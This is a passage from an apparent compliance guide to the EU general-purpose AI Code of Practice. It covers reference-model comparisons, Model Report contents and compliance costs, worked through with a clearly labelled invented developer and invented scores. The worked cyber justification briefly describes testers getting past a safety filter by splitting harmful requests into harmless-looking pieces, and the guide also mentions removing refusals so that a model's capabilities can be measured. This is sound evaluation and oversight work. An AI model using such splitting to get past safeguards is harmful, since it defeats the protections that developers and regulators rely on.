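No measure in the Code expressly lets a company do less internal testing because its model is similarly safe or safer. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluations "in addition to" internal ones, and its exemption for such models applies only to the external ones. The drafters could easily have written a similar exemption for internal tests.

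There are still reasons to think a company may do less. A recital says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and another accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk. The provision on losing a reference model also requires the company to complete any parts of the full assessment that it had "exempted and/or reduced". This wording would make little sense if the status allowed no reductions, although it could refer only to the external tests.

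*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) links proportionality to Measure 1.2, under which the results of lighter tests determine whether a company must test more broadly or deeply. Low scores would then justify a smaller testing programme. But the paper also cites the Code's recital on precaution, which matters most when the evidence is too poor for a complete assessment. A company that knows little about its reference model would therefore struggle to argue that light tests are enough.

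METR appears to have become more cautious about using comparison with an existing model to shorten the work. In August 2025, it listed "lighter-touch evaluations" among the ways a developer could save work, but in November it moved them to the list of things the developer must still do.

The safest reading is that a company can test each required risk in less depth but should not skip any of them. It could run the benchmarks properly and spend several days looking for unexpected behaviour, but skip a months-long study of whether the model helps people perform a harmful task. It should record why it considered the reduced testing sufficient.

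The AI Office appears to have published no guidance on this question, and there appears to be no public example of a company using the rule. Some companies may be using it privately, since they send their Model Reports to the AI Office and the status can remove the need to publish a summary. A small developer would do well to show the AI Office its chosen reference model and testing plan before relying on them.

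### An example

Fernhill, the invented developer from the previous section, trains its next model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It chooses as its reference an open-weight model that another company trained with more compute and released in the EU in March 2025. Fernhill retrains copies of both models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, then gives them the same tools and number of attempts at each task. All the scores below are invented.

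| Risk | Test | Number of items | Reference | Fernhill | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Questions about laboratory procedures | 400 | 46% | 39% | −7 points | ±6.8 points |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges | 200 | 22% | 29% | +7 points | ±8.5 points |
| Loss of control | Machine-learning projects | 150 | 31% | 27% | −4 points | ±10.3 points |
| Manipulation | Messages that changed a reader's opinion | 600 | 14% | 9% | −5 points | ±3.6 points |

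If p and q are the two models' scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of items, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ n].

This treats the two sets of results as independent. Both models attempt the same items, so the true margin is usually a little smaller.

For weapons, Fernhill's model is seven points behind the reference, and the margin of error is slightly less than seven, so even at the unfavourable end of the range it does no better than the reference. The result for manipulation is clearer. Fernhill can claim the status for both risks if it has enough information about the reference and finds no other important difference.

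The cyber result fails. The seven-point gap is within the margin of error, so the models might be equally capable, but Fernhill's might also be 15 points better. The safety margin exists to cover that uncertainty. To keep the claim, Fernhill would have to show that the improvement does not materially increase the risk, perhaps because all the extra successes were on beginners' exercises. That would be difficult to argue with a gap of seven points.

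On loss of control, Fernhill's model has the lower score, but the test is too small to show that it is less capable. If the scores stayed the same, Fernhill would need almost 1,000 projects to reduce the margin of error to four points. Finding that many suitable projects could cost more than hiring an evaluator.

Fernhill therefore needs external evaluators for cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for weapons or manipulation, so the comparison has roughly halved its external testing. Its paperwork is almost unchanged. It still has to update its Model Report every six months because it does not have the status for every risk.

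### What downloadable weights leave out

With the reference model's weights, Fernhill can run any test, examine the architecture and retrain the model to see what it is capable of. But a full assessment also requires information about how the developer trained the model. The Model Report has to describe the training method and data, and evaluation teams should receive relevant training data, test sets and earlier results where appropriate. The weights don't include this information, so Fernhill will have it only if the original developer publishes it.

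The missing information could change the result. Suppose the reference model saw some of the laboratory questions during training and would otherwise have scored 36%, not 46%. Fernhill's model, at 39%, would then be the more capable of the two, and Fernhill's claim for weapons would fail. Fernhill could test for this by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If the reference model did much worse on them, Fernhill should distrust its original score.

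It is less certain that incomplete information disqualifies a reference model. The Code assumes a developer has enough visibility into the model when it has everything it needs for a full assessment, but does not state that this is the only way to have enough. The safety margin also has to cover "a lack of information about the reference model", which suggests that some gaps are acceptable. METR's template mentions "weights and training details" together. An open-weight model with a detailed technical report might therefore qualify, with a wider safety margin, but weights published without training details probably would not.

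A developer can ask the original company for the missing details, though the company has no obvious reason to help a competitor. The public summary of training data that the AI Act requires may not appear until August 2027 for a model this old, and it may not be detailed enough to show whether particular test questions were in the data.

### The separate exemption from security duties

The exemption from Commitment 6, which covers protection against theft and unauthorised access, also depends on a comparison with another model, but its conditions are much simpler.

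| | Similarly safe or safer status | Security exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Release date of the other model | Before 10 July 2025, unless it has been through the Code's process | Any date |
| Information about the other model | Sufficient visibility | No stated requirement |
| Safety of the other model | No reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable | No condition |
| Result of the comparison | Equal or lower scores, and no other important difference | Inferior capabilities |
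| Scope | One risk at a time | The model as a whole |

The security exemption makes sense even if the other model is dangerous. A thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is available for free, no matter how the better one was trained.

A company can therefore qualify for one form of relief but not the other. If a much stronger open-weight model came out in 2026, Fernhill could use it to claim the security exemption, even though its own model did better at hacking than the March 2025 reference. Conversely, a model that exactly matches its reference could be similarly safe but would not be "inferior" to it, so its developer would still have to meet the security commitment unless it found a stronger downloadable model.

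The exemption can also end during development. A partly trained model may be weaker than the best open-weight model in January and stronger by March. A developer that expects its model to overtake every open-weight model should have its security in place before that happens.

### How much risk a similar model adds

The case for the rule is that attackers who can already download the reference model and remove its safeguards gain very little from a second model that is no more capable. Testing the second model as thoroughly as a new frontier model would also take up time that evaluators could spend on more dangerous models.

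Under Appendix 2, a model is not a valid reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, however many people already use it. Comparison with a reference model therefore differs from a marginal-risk clause, which would allow a developer to create a danger because competitors have already created it.

The case is weaker for accidents, because each model can fail separately. Suppose that 20 similar models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

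1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%.

Each developer can truthfully claim that its model is no riskier than the reference, but together the models are about 20 times as risky as one. The rule compares each new model with the reference separately and doesn't limit how many models can use the same reference. The rule is therefore easier to defend for weapons and cyberattacks, where an attacker needs only one capable model, than for loss of control.

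Differences in safeguards also raise the risk of misuse. If ten models each have a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests, and the filters fail independently, an attacker who tries all ten has about a 40% chance of getting through at least one. In practice, the chance would be lower because many filters share weaknesses.

A developer cannot rely on capability scores alone when comparing its model with an existing one. For example, Claude Opus 4 came out before the Code, with extra safeguards against misuse for weapons. Another company could release a downloadable model with the same biology scores, but users could remove any safeguards. The Code requires developers to consider differences in safety mitigations, so the new model should not qualify for the shorter process based on a comparison with Claude Opus 4. Developers need to check this carefully, because a benchmark run with refusals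 removed would not show the difference.

A reference model can also be a poor choice. The date condition allows older models to qualify without an assessment under the Code, and a lack of known problems may only mean that nobody has looked for them. If several companies use the same reference model, one error affects all of their models.

Small increases can also add up. If a company compares each model with the one before it and accepts a rise of 1.5 points each time, its fifth successor could score 7.5 points above the original. The Code may not allow this, because a model that skipped part of the full assessment may not qualify as a reference for the next one. The company can avoid the problem by comparing every successor with the original.

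### When a reference model loses its status

A reference model can lose its status if, for example, researchers discover that it gives much more help with weapons than anyone had realised. A company that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. The Code does not require anyone to notify the company, so the company has to watch for new evidence about a model it may not control.

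If Fernhill's reference lost its status on 1 March 2027, Fernhill would have until 1 September. A public call for evaluators would normally stay open for 20 business days, and the Code suggests at least another 20 for most evaluations. That is at least eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations, repairs to the model or a second round of tests. Fernhill should therefore keep money in reserve for the external tests it avoided.

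If the discovery about the reference suggests that the company's own model has an unacceptable risk, the company must deal with it under the ordinary rules, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary, even if the six months have not ended. A serious incident involving the reference can also require an update to the Model Report, because the Code treats the reference and the company's model as similar models.

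The grace period applies only when the reference loses its status. If Fernhill gives its own model new tools that make it more dangerous, it must complete a full assessment and update its Model Report before offering the new version. In November 2025, METR added a clause under which such a model immediately returns to the full framework. The August edition lacks this clause, so a developer using that edition should add it.

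## Writing the model report

A developer has to write a Model Report even if its model is similarly safe for every risk, but there appears to be no published template for one, official or independent. The European Commission offers a Model Documentation Form for the Code's transparency chapter but lists no equivalent for the Model Report. It has also issued templates for the training-data summary (IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025)) and the serious-incident report (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). The closest independent text is part 5 of METR's template, but this is a section of the Framework in which the company promises what its reports will contain, not a form for the report itself.

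A developer therefore has to build its outline from Commitment 7 of the Code, which divides the contents into five measures.

| Measure | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of the model, its uses, its versions and its intended behaviour |
| 7.2 | Why the risk is acceptable, when that reasoning would fail, and how the company decided |
| 7.3 | The risks, the test results, the mitigations and plans for the next six months |
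| 7.4 | Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers |
| 7.5 | Anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture |

### Describing the model

The description covers the model's architecture, training method and training data, and how these differ from those of the company's other models. It also includes the model's capabilities, propensities (such as a tendency to deceive users) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as running code or browsing the web). A high-level account is enough, and a developer that has completed the Model Documentation Form will already have much of this information.

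The developer then lists the versions it offers and explains how their risks and safeguards differ. This matters if, for example, one version can operate a computer and another can only chat.

The developer must also describe how people use the model and how it expects them to use it. Before a first release, this is mostly guesswork. Later reports can draw on evidence of actual use, which the AI Office seems to want. According to CADE, the office met signatories in July 2026 and discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests. A company that serves the model from its own computers can summarise its logs, while one that publishes the weights has to rely on surveys, public forums and customer reports.

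### Specifying intended behaviour

Measure 7.1 also calls for a model specification, an account of how the developer intends the model to behave. It has four parts: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message). The Code does not explain how detailed any of these must be.

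*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, bases its answer on the specification's purpose, which it takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether the developer's safeguards suit the model's risks. The specification should therefore include all intended behaviour that is significantly relevant to systemic risk, such as limits on how far the model may act alone. Each principle should include any detail that could significantly change the risk. For example, a rule against helping with bombs should make clear whether the model may still give general information about them. The developer should also explain how the model handles foreseeable conflicts between principles, such as "be honest" and "withhold dangerous information", and supply the system prompts for all its own products that use the model, including websites,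 mobile apps and the programming interface.

GovAI's reading covers only the principles that affect severe risks, but Measure 7.1 of the Code calls for "the principles that the model is intended to follow" without that limit. A developer that left out its rules on tone would therefore be relying on GovAI's paper, which is not legal advice and has had no formal peer review. GovAI also asks for every system prompt, while the measure mentions only "the system prompt", in the singular. GovAI's request makes sense, because the prompt for a coding agent may allow actions that the prompt for a chat window does not. A small company can satisfy both the Code's wording and GovAI's reading by attaching its whole specification and every prompt, since it has to write them anyway.

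A short passage can contain the necessary detail:

> The model may explain in general terms how explosives work and describe their history and industrial uses. It refuses to give quantities, assembly steps or advice on obtaining materials, whatever reason the user offers. If this rule conflicts with honesty, the model tells the user that it is withholding information rather than giving a false answer.

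GovAI also provides a rubric for finding omissions in the specification by comparing it with the developer's advertisements, Framework and evaluations. For example, if a company advertises that its model can work unattended overnight, but the specification contains no limits on autonomy, the specification is incomplete.

Developers of open-weight models have less control, because other people write their own system prompts. These developers can supply the prompts for their own products and a recommended default, but should not count a prompt as a safeguard if any user can delete it.

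### Reasons for proceeding

The justification under Measure 7.2 is the most important part of the report and the hardest to copy from a template. The developer has to explain in detail why each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and how large a safety margin it has allowed.

Most justifications will use one or both of two arguments. The developer can argue that the model cannot do serious harm, even when testers get its best performance. Or it can accept that the model has the ability to do serious harm and argue that safeguards will stop people from using that ability. Better tools could defeat the first argument, and a published trick for getting round refusals could defeat the second. A report that mixes the two arguments will be hard to update when one fails.

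Neither argument should rest on competitors having released something worse, which is the reasoning behind a marginal-risk clause. A company that wants to rely on an older model should use the Code's test for similarly safe models.

Measure 7.2 also requires the report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the developer has to update the report when one of these conditions occurs, so each needs to be specific enough that the developer can tell when it has happened. For example, "if an outside team shows the model completing four-hour hacking tasks half the time" is more useful than "if the model becomes more dangerous."

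The last item is how the company made its decision, including any influence from outsiders and independent evaluators. The Code requires an account of the decision to proceed, and signatories must keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. In an opinion piece, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers make important choices about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. This slightly overstates the gap, but no item in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 covers why testing stopped when it did, which affects how far anyone can trust the scores. If testing stopped because three more days of work on prompts raised the score by less than one point, that is good evidence that the testers had found most of the model's ability. The AI Office should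 also know if testing stopped because the budget ran out, which is not good evidence of this.

### Test results and random samples

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe how it identified the risks, how each could lead to harm, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what it assumed about how people would use the model. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, so that it cannot report only the model's best behavior.

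The developer must then report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each evaluation, it describes the tasks, the scoring, how testers brought out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human results and across versions and settings. It also states what access, time and computing power the testers had.

These details are necessary because the same headline figure can describe very different results. A model that makes people 2.5 times as successful at a task might raise their success rate from 2% to 5%, or from 30% to 75%. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps. Until one exists,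 a developer should give the success rates with and without the model, the number of participants and the time they had.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of what testers put in and what the model produced. Twelve evaluations therefore need at least 60 samples. Five is enough to show what kind of task the test contained and whether the model was refusing instead of failing. It is too few to reveal uncommon behaviour. If a model does something in a fraction f of its outputs, the chance that at least one of n random samples shows it is

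1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 10% and n = 5, the chance is 41%, and raising it to 95% takes 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and even without a request, the developer must include any full record of a task that materially affects the understanding of a risk. A script should draw the samples after the test is finished, and the company should save the script's random seed to prove that nobody picked flattering samples.

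Some samples will contain dangerous material. The developer can't remove this material from the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it, so the developer should send that copy through a secure channel and keep a separate version for anyone else.

### Mitigations, outside reports and wider changes

The developer describes every safety mitigation it has applied, shows that each is robust enough for the way the company distributes the model, and states each one's limits. The Code's example of a limit, which is easy to miss, is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. For an open-weight model, the main limit is usually that other people can retrain it.

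The developer states its Security Goal, lists its security measures and argues that they meet the goal. Under the Code, every company must plan for an outside attacker roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have their own attack infrastructure but no initial access to the company. The results of a simulated attack might show that such a group would fail, but a list of controls does not.

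The developer also outlines how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, how future models may differ and what new safeguards it plans. Small companies may be reluctant to put this in writing, but the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep it confidential, and the Code recognises that plans can change.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches or links to available reports from its independent evaluators and security reviewers. These evaluators and reviewers keep control over the publication of their reports, and including a report doesn't mean the developer endorses it. The developer also explains why it chose its evaluators or, if it had none, which exception it used.

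Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that affect how others manage risk, such as a much more efficient architecture, a new way to improve models, or a way to train across computers in different locations. A developer behind the frontier may have something to report here even if it might expect to write "none", because small teams often work on efficiency out of necessity. For example, DeepSeek's method of passing a large model's reasoning ability to small ones mattered more for overall risk than any of the six models it released.

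### Deadlines, delays and updates

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and the wider changes (Measure 7.5).

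For a model released on Monday 7 June 2027, the extension would last until 28 June, ignoring public holidays. Only the descriptive and supporting parts of the report can wait, because the company must complete its full risk assessment before release and the interim report includes the detailed justification.

After release, the deadlines depend on the reason for the update:

| Reason | When the update is due |
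|---|---|
| The company changes the model in a way that materially affects the justification | The company completes the new assessment and the update before offering the change |
| An incident, a new testing method or another event undermines the justification | Within a reasonable time of learning about it |
| The model is among the company's most capable | At least every six months, so by 7 December 2027 in the example |

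The company delivers each update within five business days of approving it, though the 15-day extension is also available. The update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. The six-monthly duty does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every risk. An open-weight developer should not assume that the first exception applies just because the weights are the same, since outsiders may have built tools that let the model do more.

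One report can cover several models only if the work on one model's risks can't be understood without reference to the others. A large model and a small one trained on its outputs could well qualify. Versions of a single model belong in the same report anyway. A company can also refer to information it has already given the AI Office, so its second report should be shorter than its first.

### What a small company can shorten

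SMEs and SMCs may reduce the report's "level of detail" as far as their size and capacity require. This most naturally means that they can write less about an item but can't leave it out. A recital adds that detail should be proportionate to the risk, which helps companies of any size whose models are well below their tiers. In both cases, a sensible limit is to keep enough detail for someone at the AI Office to check the conclusion.

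| Entry | What can shrink | What has to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Architecture and training, to about a page | What is new since the last model, and which tools it can use |
| Intended behaviour | Explanations of rules unrelated to severe risks | Where refusals begin, how conflicts are settled, system prompts |
| Reasons for proceeding | The history of internal discussions | An argument for each risk and for the overall risk, margins, conditions for failure |
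| Risk scenarios | The number, to one or two for each risk | A believable path from the model to the harm |
| Test methods | Public benchmarks, to a link and a note of any changes | How testers drew out the model's abilities |
| Test results | Commentary on each score | Every relevant score, including bad ones, and the five samples |
| Mitigations | Standard controls, to a list | Known weaknesses and reasons for any substitute |
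| Outside reports | The developer's summary of them | The reports, or the reason there are none |
| Wider changes | To a sentence, if there are none | Confirmation that someone checked |

The table omits risk estimates because the Code already allows every signatory to use simple ones, such as "probability: unlikely, impact: high". A small company still has to send all five samples because copying them takes minutes, so its size would hardly justify sending only two.

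The AI Office's first formal requests for information suggest which parts of a model report will cause trouble if they are thin. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. Each request must state a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that writes too little about its external evaluations may therefore have to supply much more detail at short notice.

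### What published reports offer

Companies do not have to publish full Model Reports, so the best public examples are system cards and technical reports. Four from 2025 show how much these vary. Two come from large laboratories, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, which covers open-weight models. The others are xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* and DeepSeek's first technical report on R1, an open-weight model from a company much smaller than the American laboratories.

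| | Claude 4 | gpt-oss | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 120 pages | Over 30 pages | Under 10 pages | 22 pages |
| Severe risks tested | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research, deceptive behaviour | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, deception, persuasion | None in detail |
| Methods disclosed | Purpose, setup and result of most tests | Deliberate retraining for misuse, then tests | Names of tests with brief notes | Training in detail, tests of general ability |
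| Reason for release | Stronger safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution | Below the danger threshold even after retraining | Test scores and safeguards | No safety argument |

Anthropic's card is the most useful guide to presenting uncertain evidence. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% on average with only the internet and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them without claiming that the model had reached it. A small developer with an ambiguous result can use the same reasoning, if it can afford the safeguards. The card also includes advice from Apollo Research, an outside tester, not to release an early version of the model. Unwelcome findings like this belong under Measure 7.4.

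OpenAI's card is a better example for a company that publishes weights. OpenAI assumed that attackers would retrain the model, so it trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking and tested that copy. It then listed which recommendations from outside experts it had adopted and which it had not, a format any developer can copy. Its argument that existing open models came close to the retrained model's biology scores is less suitable for the EU, because it depends partly on what competitors have released.

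The Grok 4 card covers persuasion, which the other three mostly omit, and its short tables could serve as a summary. But it includes too little detail about methods for an outsider to judge the scores. It came out on 20 August 2025, six weeks after the model, while the Code would give even a company with the full extension only three weeks.

DeepSeek's report explains training more fully than the others and could serve as an example for that part of Measure 7.1. By the rule of thumb, the main training run behind R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, so DeepSeek would probably not have needed a Model Report. The version that *Nature* published in September 2025 added a safety assessment, which rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and roughly equal to GPT-4o's. The assessment mainly covered harmful answers, so it does not show whether the model could help with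 a serious attack.

None of the four documents includes five random samples from every test or the developer's plans for the next six months, so a company that copied even the longest one would have gaps in its report. The company can reuse headings, table layouts and descriptions of public benchmarks, but it should write its own sentences because these documents do not come with METR's public-domain licence. Above all, it should not copy the reasons for release, which are specific to each model.

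### The US transparency report and internal use

California's SB 53 requires much less from a small frontier developer. Most of the seven facts in the developer's transparency report, such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, already belong in the description that Measure 7.1 requires. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under their frameworks. They may remove trade secrets and security details from the published text, whereas the report to the AI Office must be complete.

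*The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) argues for standard documentation that regulators outside Europe can also use, so that companies don't need a separate package for each jurisdiction. A small developer can get some of this benefit now by putting the seven facts on the first page of its Model Report. If a later model passes 10^26 FLOP, that page will be ready to publish in the US.

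METR's November 2025 template adds a section on internal-use risk reports. The US state laws require large developers to submit regular summaries of these reports. A model used internally can cause harm before it is released. For example, it might write code for its successor or help run the tests used to decide whether the successor is safe.

Small developers don't have to provide such summaries in the US, but the Code also covers their internal use of models. A company may use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable, and its Model Report must describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. The report is due only at release, so a company may use a model internally for months before the AI Office learns about it. A small company can keep a one-page record and update it whenever the model gets new permissions. The record should name the internal tasks, the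 systems the model can change, the person who reviews its work, and whether staff use a version with fewer safeguards. The company can later copy this page directly into its Model Report.

### A filled-in outline

By June 2027, the invented developer Fernhill has grown to sixty staff and is ready to release Fern-2, the model it compared with an open-weight reference in the previous section. It offers Fern-2 only through its own servers. All names, results and dates below are invented.

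| Part | Fixed wording | Facts Fernhill inserts | Argument Fernhill writes afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "This report covers the model named below and every version we offer in the EU." | 100 billion active parameters; 20 trillion tokens; 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP; a chat version and a coding version | Why an hour of unattended coding creates risks that the previous model did not |
| Intended behaviour | "The model follows these principles, in this order." | Nine principles, six refused topics, two system prompts | How the model settles conflicts between them |
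| Reasons for proceeding | "We will update this report if any of the following conditions occurs." | Board vote on 31 May 2027; two evaluators' findings | Why each risk and the overall risk are acceptable |
| Comparison with a reference | "We treat the model as similarly safe for the risks listed." | Weapons 39% against 46%; manipulation 9% against 14% | Why no other difference between the models increases these risks |
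| Tests | "For each test we give the tasks, scoring, elicitation, human results and five random samples." | Hacking challenges 29%; machine-learning projects 27%; 12 tests and 60 samples | What the scores mean for real attacks and loss of control |
| Safety mitigations | "Each mitigation is followed by its known limits." | Refusal training, filters, identity checks, account bans | Whether they work against a determined user |
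| Security | "Our Security Goal covers outside attackers, insiders and the others listed." | Encryption, access register, simulated attack in April 2027 | Why a ten-person professional team would probably fail |
| Next six months | "These plans may change." | A longer context and more reinforcement learning | How the changes could affect risk |
| Outside reports | "The evaluators control publication of their findings." | Reports on cyberattacks and loss of control | Why Fernhill chose these evaluators |
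| Wider changes | "We checked for changes relevant to other developers." | No new architecture; reasoning still readable | Why the new training method is not a material change |
| Changelog | "Version, date and reason for change." | 1.0, 7 June 2027, first release | None for a first version |

The fourth column is where most of the thinking goes. For cyberattacks, Fernhill might write:

> Our Framework defines the cyber tier as completing eight-hour hacking tasks half the time, and treats it as reached if the upper end of our estimate passes four hours. We found that Fern-2 completes 2.1-hour tasks half the time. The outside evaluator spent longer on tools and prompts and found 2.6 hours, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 3.7. We use the evaluator's result because it is higher. At that level, Fern-2 might still succeed at about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, so we also rely on safeguards.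 It solved 58 of 200 challenges with the safeguards off and five with them on. Testers who split requests into harmless-looking pieces got past the filter in nine of 40 attempts, so we monitor for this pattern and suspend accounts that show it. Our reasoning would fail if anyone showed Fern-2 completing four-hour tasks half the time, if its weights became public, or if testers got past the filter in more than a third of attempts.

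Only the first sentence could go unchanged into the next model's report. The "quarter" comes from the curve used earlier for the cyber tier, with k = 1:

1 ÷ (1 + 8 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 25%

The passage discloses a weakness in the filter and gives conditions that Fernhill can check, but the AI Office could still object that 40 attempts are too few. Nine successes in 40 is 22.5%, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate could already be above the one-third limit. With 200 attempts and the same success rate, the margin would fall to about six points and the upper end of the range to about 28%. Fernhill should run the extra attempts before it sends the report.

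## How much work a template saves

Fernhill could write the fixed wording in its Model Report in an afternoon, but running the tests, simulating the attack and working out the argument about the cyber tier take months. A template shortens only the writing, so its value depends on how much of the total work is writing.

| Cost | What the company pays for | What a template contributes |
|---|---|---|
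| Drafting | Reading the rules, writing both documents, getting them approved | Structure, legal terms and routine clauses |
| In-house evaluation | Building and running tests, drawing out the model's best performance, analysing results | A list of what to test and report |
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators' fees, computing power, staff time to support them | A standard description of the access they need |
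| Security | Controls, monitoring, simulated attacks | A checklist of controls |
| Continuing duties | Monitoring after release, incident reports, updates, reviews | Forms, deadlines and a changelog |

A template can also add work. If a company copies a promise to run monthly security tests and has to run ten more tests a year as a result, at three person-days each, the promise adds 30 person-days of work a year.

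### Official estimates

The main official figures come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. They mostly concern companies that make or use AI systems such as recruitment software.

| Proposed change | How the Commission calculated the saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter documentation for SMCs | 25% of €8,000, for 1,250 companies | €2.5 million |
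| Delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies | €222.75 million |
| Ending registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 2.5 hours at €40, for 1,485 companies | €148,500 |
| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials at €60,000 each | €3.7 million, for public authorities |

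Lighter documentation accounts for less than 1% of the total. Eunews (2025) appeared to credit simplified documentation and similar relief for smaller companies with at least €225 million a year, but that figure matches the sum of the first and third rows, so nearly all of it comes from the staff-training duty.

Even €2.5 million looks too high. The €8,000 comes from the AI Act's original impact assessment, and the 25% is an assumption that the Commission calls conservative. To count the companies, it assumed that 41% of the EU's 38,000 SMCs use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of the developers:

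38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 520

The calculation gives about 1,270 without the 41%, so the Commission may have left out that step. With 520 companies, the saving would be about €1 million.

The 34% in the second row is an estimate of the value of knowing what counts as compliance. The Commission asked companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early how much more they would have to spend without harmonised standards (technical specifications that explain how to meet a legal requirement). A fifth expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. With 80% for the first group and the midpoint for the other two, the average is 34% only if the companies that gave no figure count as zero. Without those companies, it would be about 57%.

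The survey drew only 44 responses, and the companies were guessing about rules that mostly did not yet apply. Still, they expected clear standards to affect their costs far more than the Commission expects shorter documents to. A separate panel of SMEs was also asked about difficulties with the Act: 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, 18% named access to standards, guidance or tools, and only 12% mentioned a lack of resources. A template that shows which rule each clause addresses, as METR's key does, may therefore save more time on legal research than on writing.

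The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings. The estimates are also for the proposal, not the law that followed. For example, the Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), a March draft, kept the registration duty in a simpler form.

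The table has no row for a Framework, a Model Report or any other duty of a general-purpose model provider. The European Commission acknowledges it has no reliable evidence for estimating the cost of its other measures. On its page about the Code, the Commission says signing will reduce a provider's administrative burden compared with other ways of proving compliance, but doesn't say by how much.

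Fiscal analyses of US state bills don't help much here because they normally estimate the cost to the state's budget, not to companies. For a small frontier developer, the cost of the transparency report should be trivial. Publishing the report's seven facts would cost about €100 if it took as long as the Commission allows for a database registration.

Running automated tests can also be fairly cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 attempts at tasks with nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. The tasks tested general abilities such as coding and web navigation. Testing for dangerous abilities takes much more work from specialists, who have to build realistic tasks and keep trying to improve the model's score.

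### An illustrative budget

The official figures don't cover the two main documents, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a company's first Framework and Model Report take 40 person-days to write, its own tests take 160, and outside tests take 80. The figure for outside tests assumes four testers working for 20 business days, the minimum time the Code suggests for most evaluations. The total is 280 person-days.

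A template that cuts drafting to 15 days saves

25 ÷ 280 ≈ 9%.

Dropping the outside tests saves

80 ÷ 280 ≈ 29%.

A company can use a comparison with a reference model to skip all the outside tests only if its own model is similarly safe for every risk. If its model is similarly safe for half the risks, as Fernhill's was, the company might save 40 days. But it would also have to test the reference model. If that took 15 days, the net saving would be 25 days, the same as from the template.

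The template's share changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Drafting without the template | Other work | Days saved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 40 | 240 | 25 | 9% |
| The template covers only the Framework | 40 | 240 | 17 | 6% |
| The budget includes security and a year of continuing duties | 40 | 460 | 25 | 5% |
| The company has never dealt with a regulator | 100 | 240 | 70 | 21% |
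| The model is similarly safe for every risk and the company's own tests are lighter | 40 | 60 | 25 | 25% |
| The company is releasing its second model | 15 | 200 | 5 | 2% |

If D is the number of drafting days, T is all the other work, and f is the fraction of drafting that the template removes, then

share saved = f × D ÷ (D + T).

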